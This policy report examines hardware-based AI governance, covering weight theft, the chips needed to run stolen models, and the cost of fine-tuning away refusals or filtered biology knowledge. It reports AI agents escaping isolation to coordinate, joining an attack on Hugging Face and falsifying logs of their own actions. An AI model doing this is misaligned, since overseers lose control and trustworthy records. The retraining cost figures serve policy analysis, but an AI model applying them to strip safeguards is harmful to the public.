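# The limits of governing AI through hardware: stolen weights, falling compute needs and chips already sold

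## What are physical chokepoints, and why rely on them when computers can be broken into?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. Governments already practise a version of it. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations and put strict controls on the equipment for making them. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to AI models built with more than a certain amount of computation. Bolder proposals would have states count chips, send inspectors into data centres and forbid the largest training projects.

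A physical chokepoint is an input that is scarce, visible and hard to copy. AI hardware is all three. A large AI data centre is an industrial building with the electricity supply of a town, only a handful of companies can make the chips inside it, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. Software offers no similar chokepoint, and attackers keep finding ways into computers whose owners thought them safe. This has created interest in a breach-resistant regime, a set of rules that can still be enforced if attackers can break into any networked computer. Physical controls are the obvious basis for such a regime, but they have limits that follow from how developers make AI models and how people use them.

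### Weights, training and FLOP

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Leading models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Developers produce the weights by training the model on thousands of chips. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model huge amounts of text or other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

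Most of that work goes into a general first phase called pre-training. Fine-tuning, which comes later and needs far less computation, trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of data to improve it at some task or change how it behaves. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service gives so many answers that the total can exceed the computation used in training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long report that much later work builds on, cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

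Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. The usual yardstick for chip speed is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or nearly 10^15. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add up a mixed stock. At full speed, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take twelve days.

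A model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as developers increase the computation, the data and the number of weights together, a pattern known as a scaling law. Developers have scaled up accordingly. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards, and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, doubling their performance per dollar every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips. Anyone who wants to build a leading model therefore needs a conspicuous amount of hardware.

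Computation is less closely linked to danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the folded shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A harmful specialised model trained with the same amount of computation would fall below most of the thresholds that governments have considered.

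### Why planners assume a break-in

Every non-physical way of controlling AI depends on a computer doing what its owner wants. A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but they sit on a server, and an intruder who copies them can easily pass the copies on. A software licence can stop a program from starting without a valid key, but a person in full control of the machine can remove the check. Passwords, user permissions and filters on a hosted model's answers don't constrain someone who has bypassed them and taken the weights. The law also does little to recall information once it is out. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

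According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, even though they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some also worked out how to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, which is a good reason not to make enforcement depend on log files.

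The assumption that any networked computer can be broken into is deliberately pessimistic, because a regime that must hold for years, against states as well as criminals, can't count on every defence working every time, and a theft of weights can't be undone. Many attacks do fail, and good security makes the rest harder.

### What survives a break-in

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through computing hardware on four properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from very few suppliers. They rate compute high on all four. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability. Their argument is about governance in general and break-ins are a small part of it, but some of the four properties hold up better than others when computers can be broken into.

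A large data centre remains detectable even if an intruder or a dishonest owner falsifies what its computers report. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and it needs a grid connection and permits for a site that size. Satellites can observe much of this without access to the operator's network. The evidence is coarse, however. An operator might put the machines underground or inside another industrial site, and even a visible data centre reveals little about what it is computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of twenty proposed mechanisms, rates power monitoring as deployable today for rough detection. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false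 alarm.

Chips and weights differ most in excludability. Two people cannot use the same chip capacity at the same moment. Hackers can hijack a cluster, but an owner who notices can shut them out, if necessary by unplugging the machines, and they are left with no more computing power than they had before. This depends heavily on the owner noticing, and Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring energy and compute use for signs of an intrusion. If weights are stolen, the owner has no similar way to stop the thief from using the copy.

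Computing power can be only partly measured if the computers themselves can be broken into. An inspector can count the chips at a site and multiply by their rated speed to get the most the site could have computed in a month. It is harder to establish what the chips actually did. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, and several proposals would use them, but low-level software can access these counters, and Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Ansari judges them the weakest of the metering options against a hostile owner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly warns that the features in recent chips that keep data confidential during a computation probably would not hold against every state. A count that can withstand a break-in has to start with objects that people can inspect and meters that do not depend on the operator's own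 machines.

The chip supply chain may be the hardest thing to steal. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. A hacker could in principle copy all three firms' designs and still be far from having a working factory, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A bigger threat than theft is that a rival supply chain could develop legitimately over time, and China already has the beginnings of one.

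All of this works best for large clusters. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as twenty American households use on average, so a satellite won't find them. For small clusters, a regime has to rely on sales records, inspections and informants, which are also physical or human but much less dependable.

### A draft treaty as the test case

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it sets out a full treaty on these lines, with numbers. The draft is severe because the researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until there is a safe way to do it, which they think could take decades. It is only a proposal, and they acknowledge that the political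 will for it does not exist.

The draft centers on two thresholds for training compute. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the plan in advance, submit the code and data for review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. An international technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

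The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning, and counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as fine-tuning. It includes this rule because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using those models, but they think one can stop large modifications.

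The hardware rules exist to make these limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them, or share a workload, so an owner can't avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect nearly all private individuals. Governments would have to find the chips already in circulation. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed, and any factory they couldn't monitor this way would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could expect to be refused AI chips. The draft also restricts some research, because better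 algorithms would weaken the limits on hardware. Inspectors would check that declared chips do only permitted work, such as running existing models.

The sixteen-chip limit is based on how long an unmonitored cluster of that size would take to reach the compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed but use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These two adjustments cancel out, so sixteen chips deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring should begin, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. They call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair.

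The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for fine-tuning, but by the same division, someone secretly holding sixteen chips could reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Training a forbidden model from scratch would take them two years. The hardware rules therefore do far more to enforce the ban on new models than the ban on altering existing ones.

Some parts of the draft would survive a break-in better than others. On-site inspectors and measurements of power and heat from outside the chips should hold up. The draft's verification methods also include operators' own declarations of what they are running and remote deactivation of chips, which depend on systems that an attacker might control. One clause could make theft easier because it allows the technical body to ask for copies of a model during a monitored run, including the finished version, and a central collection of weights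 is an attractive target. Keeping those copies at the training site, as the draft allows for code and data, would be safer.

### How far this goes beyond existing law

No law now in force goes nearly that far. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may also argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size. Training with more than 10^23 FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose, and providers of general-purpose models must document them. The Commission can enforce these rules, including with fines, from 2 August 2026.

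California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The law mainly requires developers to write safety frameworks and report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report to the US government at the same computing threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

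| Training FLOP above | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Advance report and inspectors' approval | No threshold |
| 10^23 | Ban on fine-tuning runs of this size | EU: documentation duties for general-purpose models |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training runs | No threshold |
| 10^25 | Ban continues | EU: notification, risk reduction, security |
| 10^26 | Ban continues | California: safety frameworks, incident reports |

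The draft's ban thus begins at a hundredth of California's threshold, and neither the EU nor California bans training runs of any size. The draft would have outlawed training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anyone can download. The gap with the EU is even wider on fine-tuning. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10^24, about thirty times the draft's ceiling, and the main duty is to document the change.

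Ansari points out that the thresholds in both the EU's rules and the former federal order relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A company could evade such a rule by reporting a false number, without hacking anything.

Even if states adopted the far stricter draft and enforced it fully, people with copies of existing models, whether stolen or freely downloaded, could still run and retrain them on clusters below the sixteen-chip line. Better algorithms could keep reducing the FLOP that a given capability requires, so the same threshold would allow more capable models each year. Chips sold before the tracking began would remain untracked until somebody found them.

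## How much hardware does it take to use a stolen model?

A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the hardware that was used to train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few.

### Why training takes so much more computation

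A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or around 750 words, takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed performs that many operations in two seconds.

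Suppose the developer trained this model with 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's law begins to apply. The model would use the same amount of computation to write 50 trillion tokens. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, ten thousand H100s would finish the training in just under four months, while sixteen would take almost 200 years.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training and inference. But the next token may need a different fraction, so whoever runs the model must still keep all the weights quickly accessible, and memory is usually the first obstacle for a thief with a small cluster.

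### Does the model fit?

A model's size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes each weight takes up. A trillion weights at 8 bits (one byte) each take up 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte. Barnett gives about the same total for the top open-weight models. The leading closed models may well be larger, but their developers generally keep the sizes secret.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, at 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits with 280 gigabytes to spare.

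A thief can also shrink the model by rounding each weight more coarsely, so that it takes fewer bits to store. For a trillion weights, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Memory left over on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | Does not fit |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 280 GB |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 780 GB |

At 4 bits the model fits in a single standard server with eight chips, and sixteen chips could just about hold a model of 2.5 trillion weights. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually by a little at 8 bits and by more at 4, though developers can limit the loss by training the model to account for the rounding. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights at about 4 bits so that it would run on one 80-gigabyte chip.

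Memory is also less of a barrier than it appears from the table. If a model is slightly too big for the chips' memory, its user can keep some of the weights in the server's ordinary memory and accept slower answers.

### How many copies a small cluster can run

The memory left after loading the weights limits how much work the cluster can do. While a model works on a task, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Several tasks can share one set of weights, but each needs its own store of results. A useful measure of the cluster's capacity is therefore how many tasks it can run at once. Each task acts as a separate working copy of the model.

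The memory a task needs depends on the model's design. According to DeepSeek's published figures, the store takes about 70 kilobytes per token in its V3 model and 516 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A long task of 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama. Both models have fewer than a trillion weights, but they give an idea of the range. At those sizes, 280 gigabytes could hold between five and forty long tasks at once.

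The speed of each task depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory, which Nvidia lists as 3.35 terabytes per second for an H100. To add one token to every task, the cluster has to read the weights and the stored results once. Sixteen chips with full memories take about 24 milliseconds to do this, so each task advances by at most about 40 tokens per second. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to exchange data. A mixture-of-experts model could be faster when only a few tasks are running, because the chips would not read all the weights each time. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

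A data centre with 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 such groups of sixteen, which by the same arithmetic would have room for roughly 30,000 to 250,000 long tasks.

Forty tasks running day and night work as many hours as 168 people on a forty-hour week. The thief gets something like the staff of a medium-sized company, or of a small office if the model needs more memory per task. The large data centre gets the equivalent of up to a million people. Storing the weights at 4 bits would free enough memory to raise the thief's range from 5–40 tasks to 15–110, but the data centre would still be able to run far more.

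### What longer reasoning adds

A model's abilities depend partly on how it is run after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a user can get more out of the same weights by using more computation on each question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or attempt a problem many times, or several models can work on the problem and combine their answers. Software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory can have a similar effect, and this software is also easy to copy.

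Ansari illustrates the trade between training and inference compute with hypothetical numbers. With enough extra computation at inference, a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might reach a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, so the example shows why a limit on training compute is an uncertain guide to what a model can do. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the former American one both left out inference.

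Having more chips helps when a model can attempt a problem repeatedly, and how much it helps depends on how hard the problem is. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries therefore needs about 700 tries for an even chance of success. If each try takes an hour, a thief whose cluster runs forty tasks at once can finish them in 18 hours, so the lack of hardware delays the thief by less than a day. If the model solves the problem only once in a million tries, an even chance of success takes two years on the same cluster, but three hours in a data centre that runs 250,000 tasks at once.

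All of this assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the failures. That is easy when the answer is a computer program that either runs or crashes, or a proof that software can check. It is much harder when the answer is a business plan or a laboratory procedure.

Extra chips help less with long chains of reasoning, because each step depends on the one before. At 40 tokens per second, the small cluster would need about seven hours to write a million tokens of reasoning on one problem. A richer owner could speed this up by spreading the model over more chips, but only to a limited extent. The thief would notice the slowness mostly on work that takes many such rounds, such as a research project.

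Barnett argues that this could help regulators, because a dangerous result that takes a great deal of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which the regime would already be monitoring. That seems right for problems the model solves once in a million tries, but it gives no protection where the stolen model can succeed within a few hundred.

### Which harms need scale

Selling access to a stolen model requires large-scale computing. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market. Mass surveillance and personalised propaganda also need large amounts of inference, since the work grows with the number of people targeted.

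AI research is probably in the same group. Barnett worries especially about models that can automate it, because they could find more efficient training methods through inference alone. A thief running forty tasks at once could try this, but they would be competing with companies that can run thousands of times as many, and they would have few chips left to test ideas on. They also could not train a large successor, so their copy would stay the same except for changes they could make through retraining that needs little compute.

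Other harms need only one competent copy, because someone who wants advice on making a biological weapon, or wants to find one serious flaw in widely used software, needs a good answer more than many answers. The small cluster could write even a detailed technical plan of 300,000 tokens in about two hours. Making the weapon would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, which chip controls don't restrict.

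Recent cyberattacks fall on both sides of this line. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, far more than sixteen chips could run at once on a large model, though it is unclear whether the attack needed that many. The attack on OpenAI was much smaller. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies the intruders as researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that they did it as a security test and reached OpenAI's private code. The researchers were skilled, so the model was not solely responsible for their success, but a small team with one good model was enough to carry out the attack.

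Defenders with a large data centre have an advantage over a thief because they can run the same model thousands of times to look for the same flaws, and can start before any thief has a copy. This works well for software that its makers can repair quickly, but less well for old equipment that nobody updates, and it does little against a pathogen.

### How well companies guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, provides the most common scale for the security of weights. It has five levels, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, companies would have to invest far more than they were investing to make their weights adequately secure, and that they needed to start at once.

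More than two years later, the leading companies are about halfway up the scale. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, the company had called sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no leading developer could stop them.

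Anthropic's security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and those state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The company expected to need a higher standard later to stop states from stealing weights.

Securing weights against the strongest attackers will take a long time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks this among the hardest problems in AI security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, suggests that reaching security level 5 could take five years of research and development. More money would help with some of the work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

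No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading company's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and the *Financial Times* story a year later was about weaknesses, not a theft. However, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about the company's technology.

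The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that nobody has succeeded. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know about the theft or might choose not to disclose it. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that no rule then in force made developers tell the public when AI systems escaped their containment, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures.

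### Why nobody can undo a theft

After a theft, both the company and the thief have the weights. A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, and each further copy costs almost nothing. The thief doesn't need chips right away, because the file will work just as well in two years.

A company can do little once a model's weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation. The weights leaked from a limited release rather than a break-in, and the model was weak by today's standards, but copies of a stronger model would stay in circulation too.

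Barnett accepts that if a thief shared weights with only a few people, the authorities might find them all in time, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of them had made another copy.

Deletion is hard to prove even when the developer cooperates. During training, a developer runs many copies of the weights on different chips and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout. Any of these could be the source of a hidden copy. A country could delete them all and still be unable to convince a rival that it had. The developer might also keep a copy on purpose, which would be much easier than stealing one as an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors could watch the developer's computers from the moment they learned of a dangerous model, but someone might already have taken a copy.

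This makes it important to protect weights from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model in a few physical locations, with security that the other side can check. Otherwise monitors would have to watch every machine that might be running it. According to the paper, strong security may be the only chance to monitor inference at all, but protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

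Scher and colleagues would rather avoid the problem by stopping before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference. Their draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because they considered them safe in 2025. A treaty that came after the first dangerous model would also have to control inference, which they expect to be more invasive.

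## How cheaply can a copied model be retrained for harm?

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the filters on the hosted version, but other safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also remove dangerous subjects from the pre-training data. Anyone with the weights can try to reverse both by fine-tuning.

Removing a copied model's refusals is very cheap. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out has also been cheap in published experiments, but the models were small. Teaching a model a skill it never had can cost millions of dollars and may not work.

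### What fine-tuning costs

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses to process that token. This is three times as many as inference, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. *Kimi K2.5*, an open-weight Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token.

Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion active weights on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 books, takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 working at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed could do this in about half a day, which would cost about $50 at a rental price of $4 an hour.

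Pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning because it uses far more text. If the developer pre-trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training took 150,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, more than 500 times what the fine-tuning run used. Even under the treaty's separate fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP, someone could train this model on more than 500 billion tokens.

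However, one chip could not hold the model, so the hardware requirement depends on memory. Ordinary fine-tuning stores several numbers for each weight, including the latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. A common setup needs 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. That is the memory of 200 H100s, far more chips than anyone could keep unregistered under the draft.

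Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices alongside it, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, while W contains d × k. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 67 million in W.

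The frozen weights still have to fit in memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and a trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000, leaving 280. If LoRA trains 0.4% as many numbers, at 16 bytes each, those take up another 64. That leaves about 200 gigabytes for intermediate results, which is tight but probably workable. LoRA therefore makes it feasible to retrain a very large model on a cluster small enough to stay unregistered. It reduces arithmetic much less than memory, perhaps by a third, because training still runs every token through the whole model.

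LoRA trains few parameters, so it can store only a limited amount of new information. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that LoRA may lack the capacity to learn capabilities at the scale of pre-training. This would limit someone who wants to teach a model a large new field, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

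### Removing refusals

Before releasing gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI trained it further to make it comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities on benchmarks such as a hard science test. The paper gives no separate cost for this step but describes it as needing only mild tuning.

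In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each tampered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

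The 10% condition makes the result more convincing. Hossain and colleagues found that without it, an attacker can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost too much ability to be much practical help.

Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights. But Hossain and colleagues cite a review finding that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A defence tested only by its inventors therefore deserves some suspicion.

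A thief who stole a version of a model without refusals might not have to retrain it. Companies keep such versions for their own testing, and Wallace and colleagues used one for o3, a closed OpenAI model, as a comparison. A copy saved before safety training would also largely comply with harmful requests.

### Restoring knowledge the developer left out

Removing a model's refusals won't bring out knowledge it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering the training data works as a safeguard. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they first removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

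The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pre-training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles how a trained model processes a subject internally. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

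The attacks were still inexpensive. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two H200s, a later Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of undoing the filter at under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

That assumption may be weak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data would be harder to get than chips. The project that produced their biology text and test questions cost over $200,000, even though it deliberately collected fairly safe material. Finding and checking text about real weapons would take experts, which a government could easily manage but a small group might not.

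An attacker can also give the model relevant documents along with the question instead of fine-tuning it. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of this kind. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the documents, but no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An attacker may gain little this way, since, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can find the documents can read them without a model.

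### Making filtered knowledge harder to restore

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more effective by removing individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

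Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, and added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during pre-training, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. Suppression therefore increased the amount of text needed twentyfold, but one H100 can train a model this small on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

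Roland and colleagues trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer can remove a module before giving the model to people who don't need that subject. The remaining model resists retraining about as well as a filtered model does, at least against the small attack they tried, which used about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that a larger attack would recover some of the knowledge. The method wouldn't protect against a thief who copied the modules too, so a developer worried about theft would have to store them separately.

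Specialised biology models are harder to safeguard, because developers usually release their weights and rely mainly on filtering the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, and the gap grew with model size. Retraining on the missing proteins almost closed the gap. Even in the most expensive case, retraining took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. It also made the model slightly worse at other proteins.

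### Would it stay cheap for a large model?

These prices are low partly because the models are tiny by commercial standards. The price of retraining a stolen leading model would depend on whether the compute needed to restore knowledge grows with the compute used in pre-training. A crude way to estimate it is to calculate each experiment's fine-tuning compute as a share of its pre-training compute, then apply that share to a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. The times below are for sixteen H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

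| Experiment | FLOP to restore the knowledge | Share of pre-training | Time for a 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 6 × 10^14 | 0.0005% | 9 hours |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.3 × 10^16 | 0.01% | 7 days |
| O'Brien and colleagues | up to 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.06% | 40 days |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 | 0.25–0.4% | 6–10 months |

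The range is very wide. The experiments measured different kinds of knowledge in different ways, and the shares may not hold for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the share falls as language models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises for protein models. The times could therefore be too long or too short.

Still, filtering might protect a very large model better than the "under $100" figure suggests. At the top of the range, the retraining would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP and take a hidden sixteen-chip cluster most of a year. For a model pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would also require 120 billion tokens of text (0.4%), while the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used contains about 150 million. But an attacker who wants help with one pathogen may not need to restore everything that was filtered out, and would probably need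 far less retraining.

### Adding abilities the model never had

Wallace and colleagues went further than removing refusals and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who could spend, for example, seven figures in dollars on computing and had good technical skills and strong training tools, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods for training its reasoning models.

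In biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's tests, by one point. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

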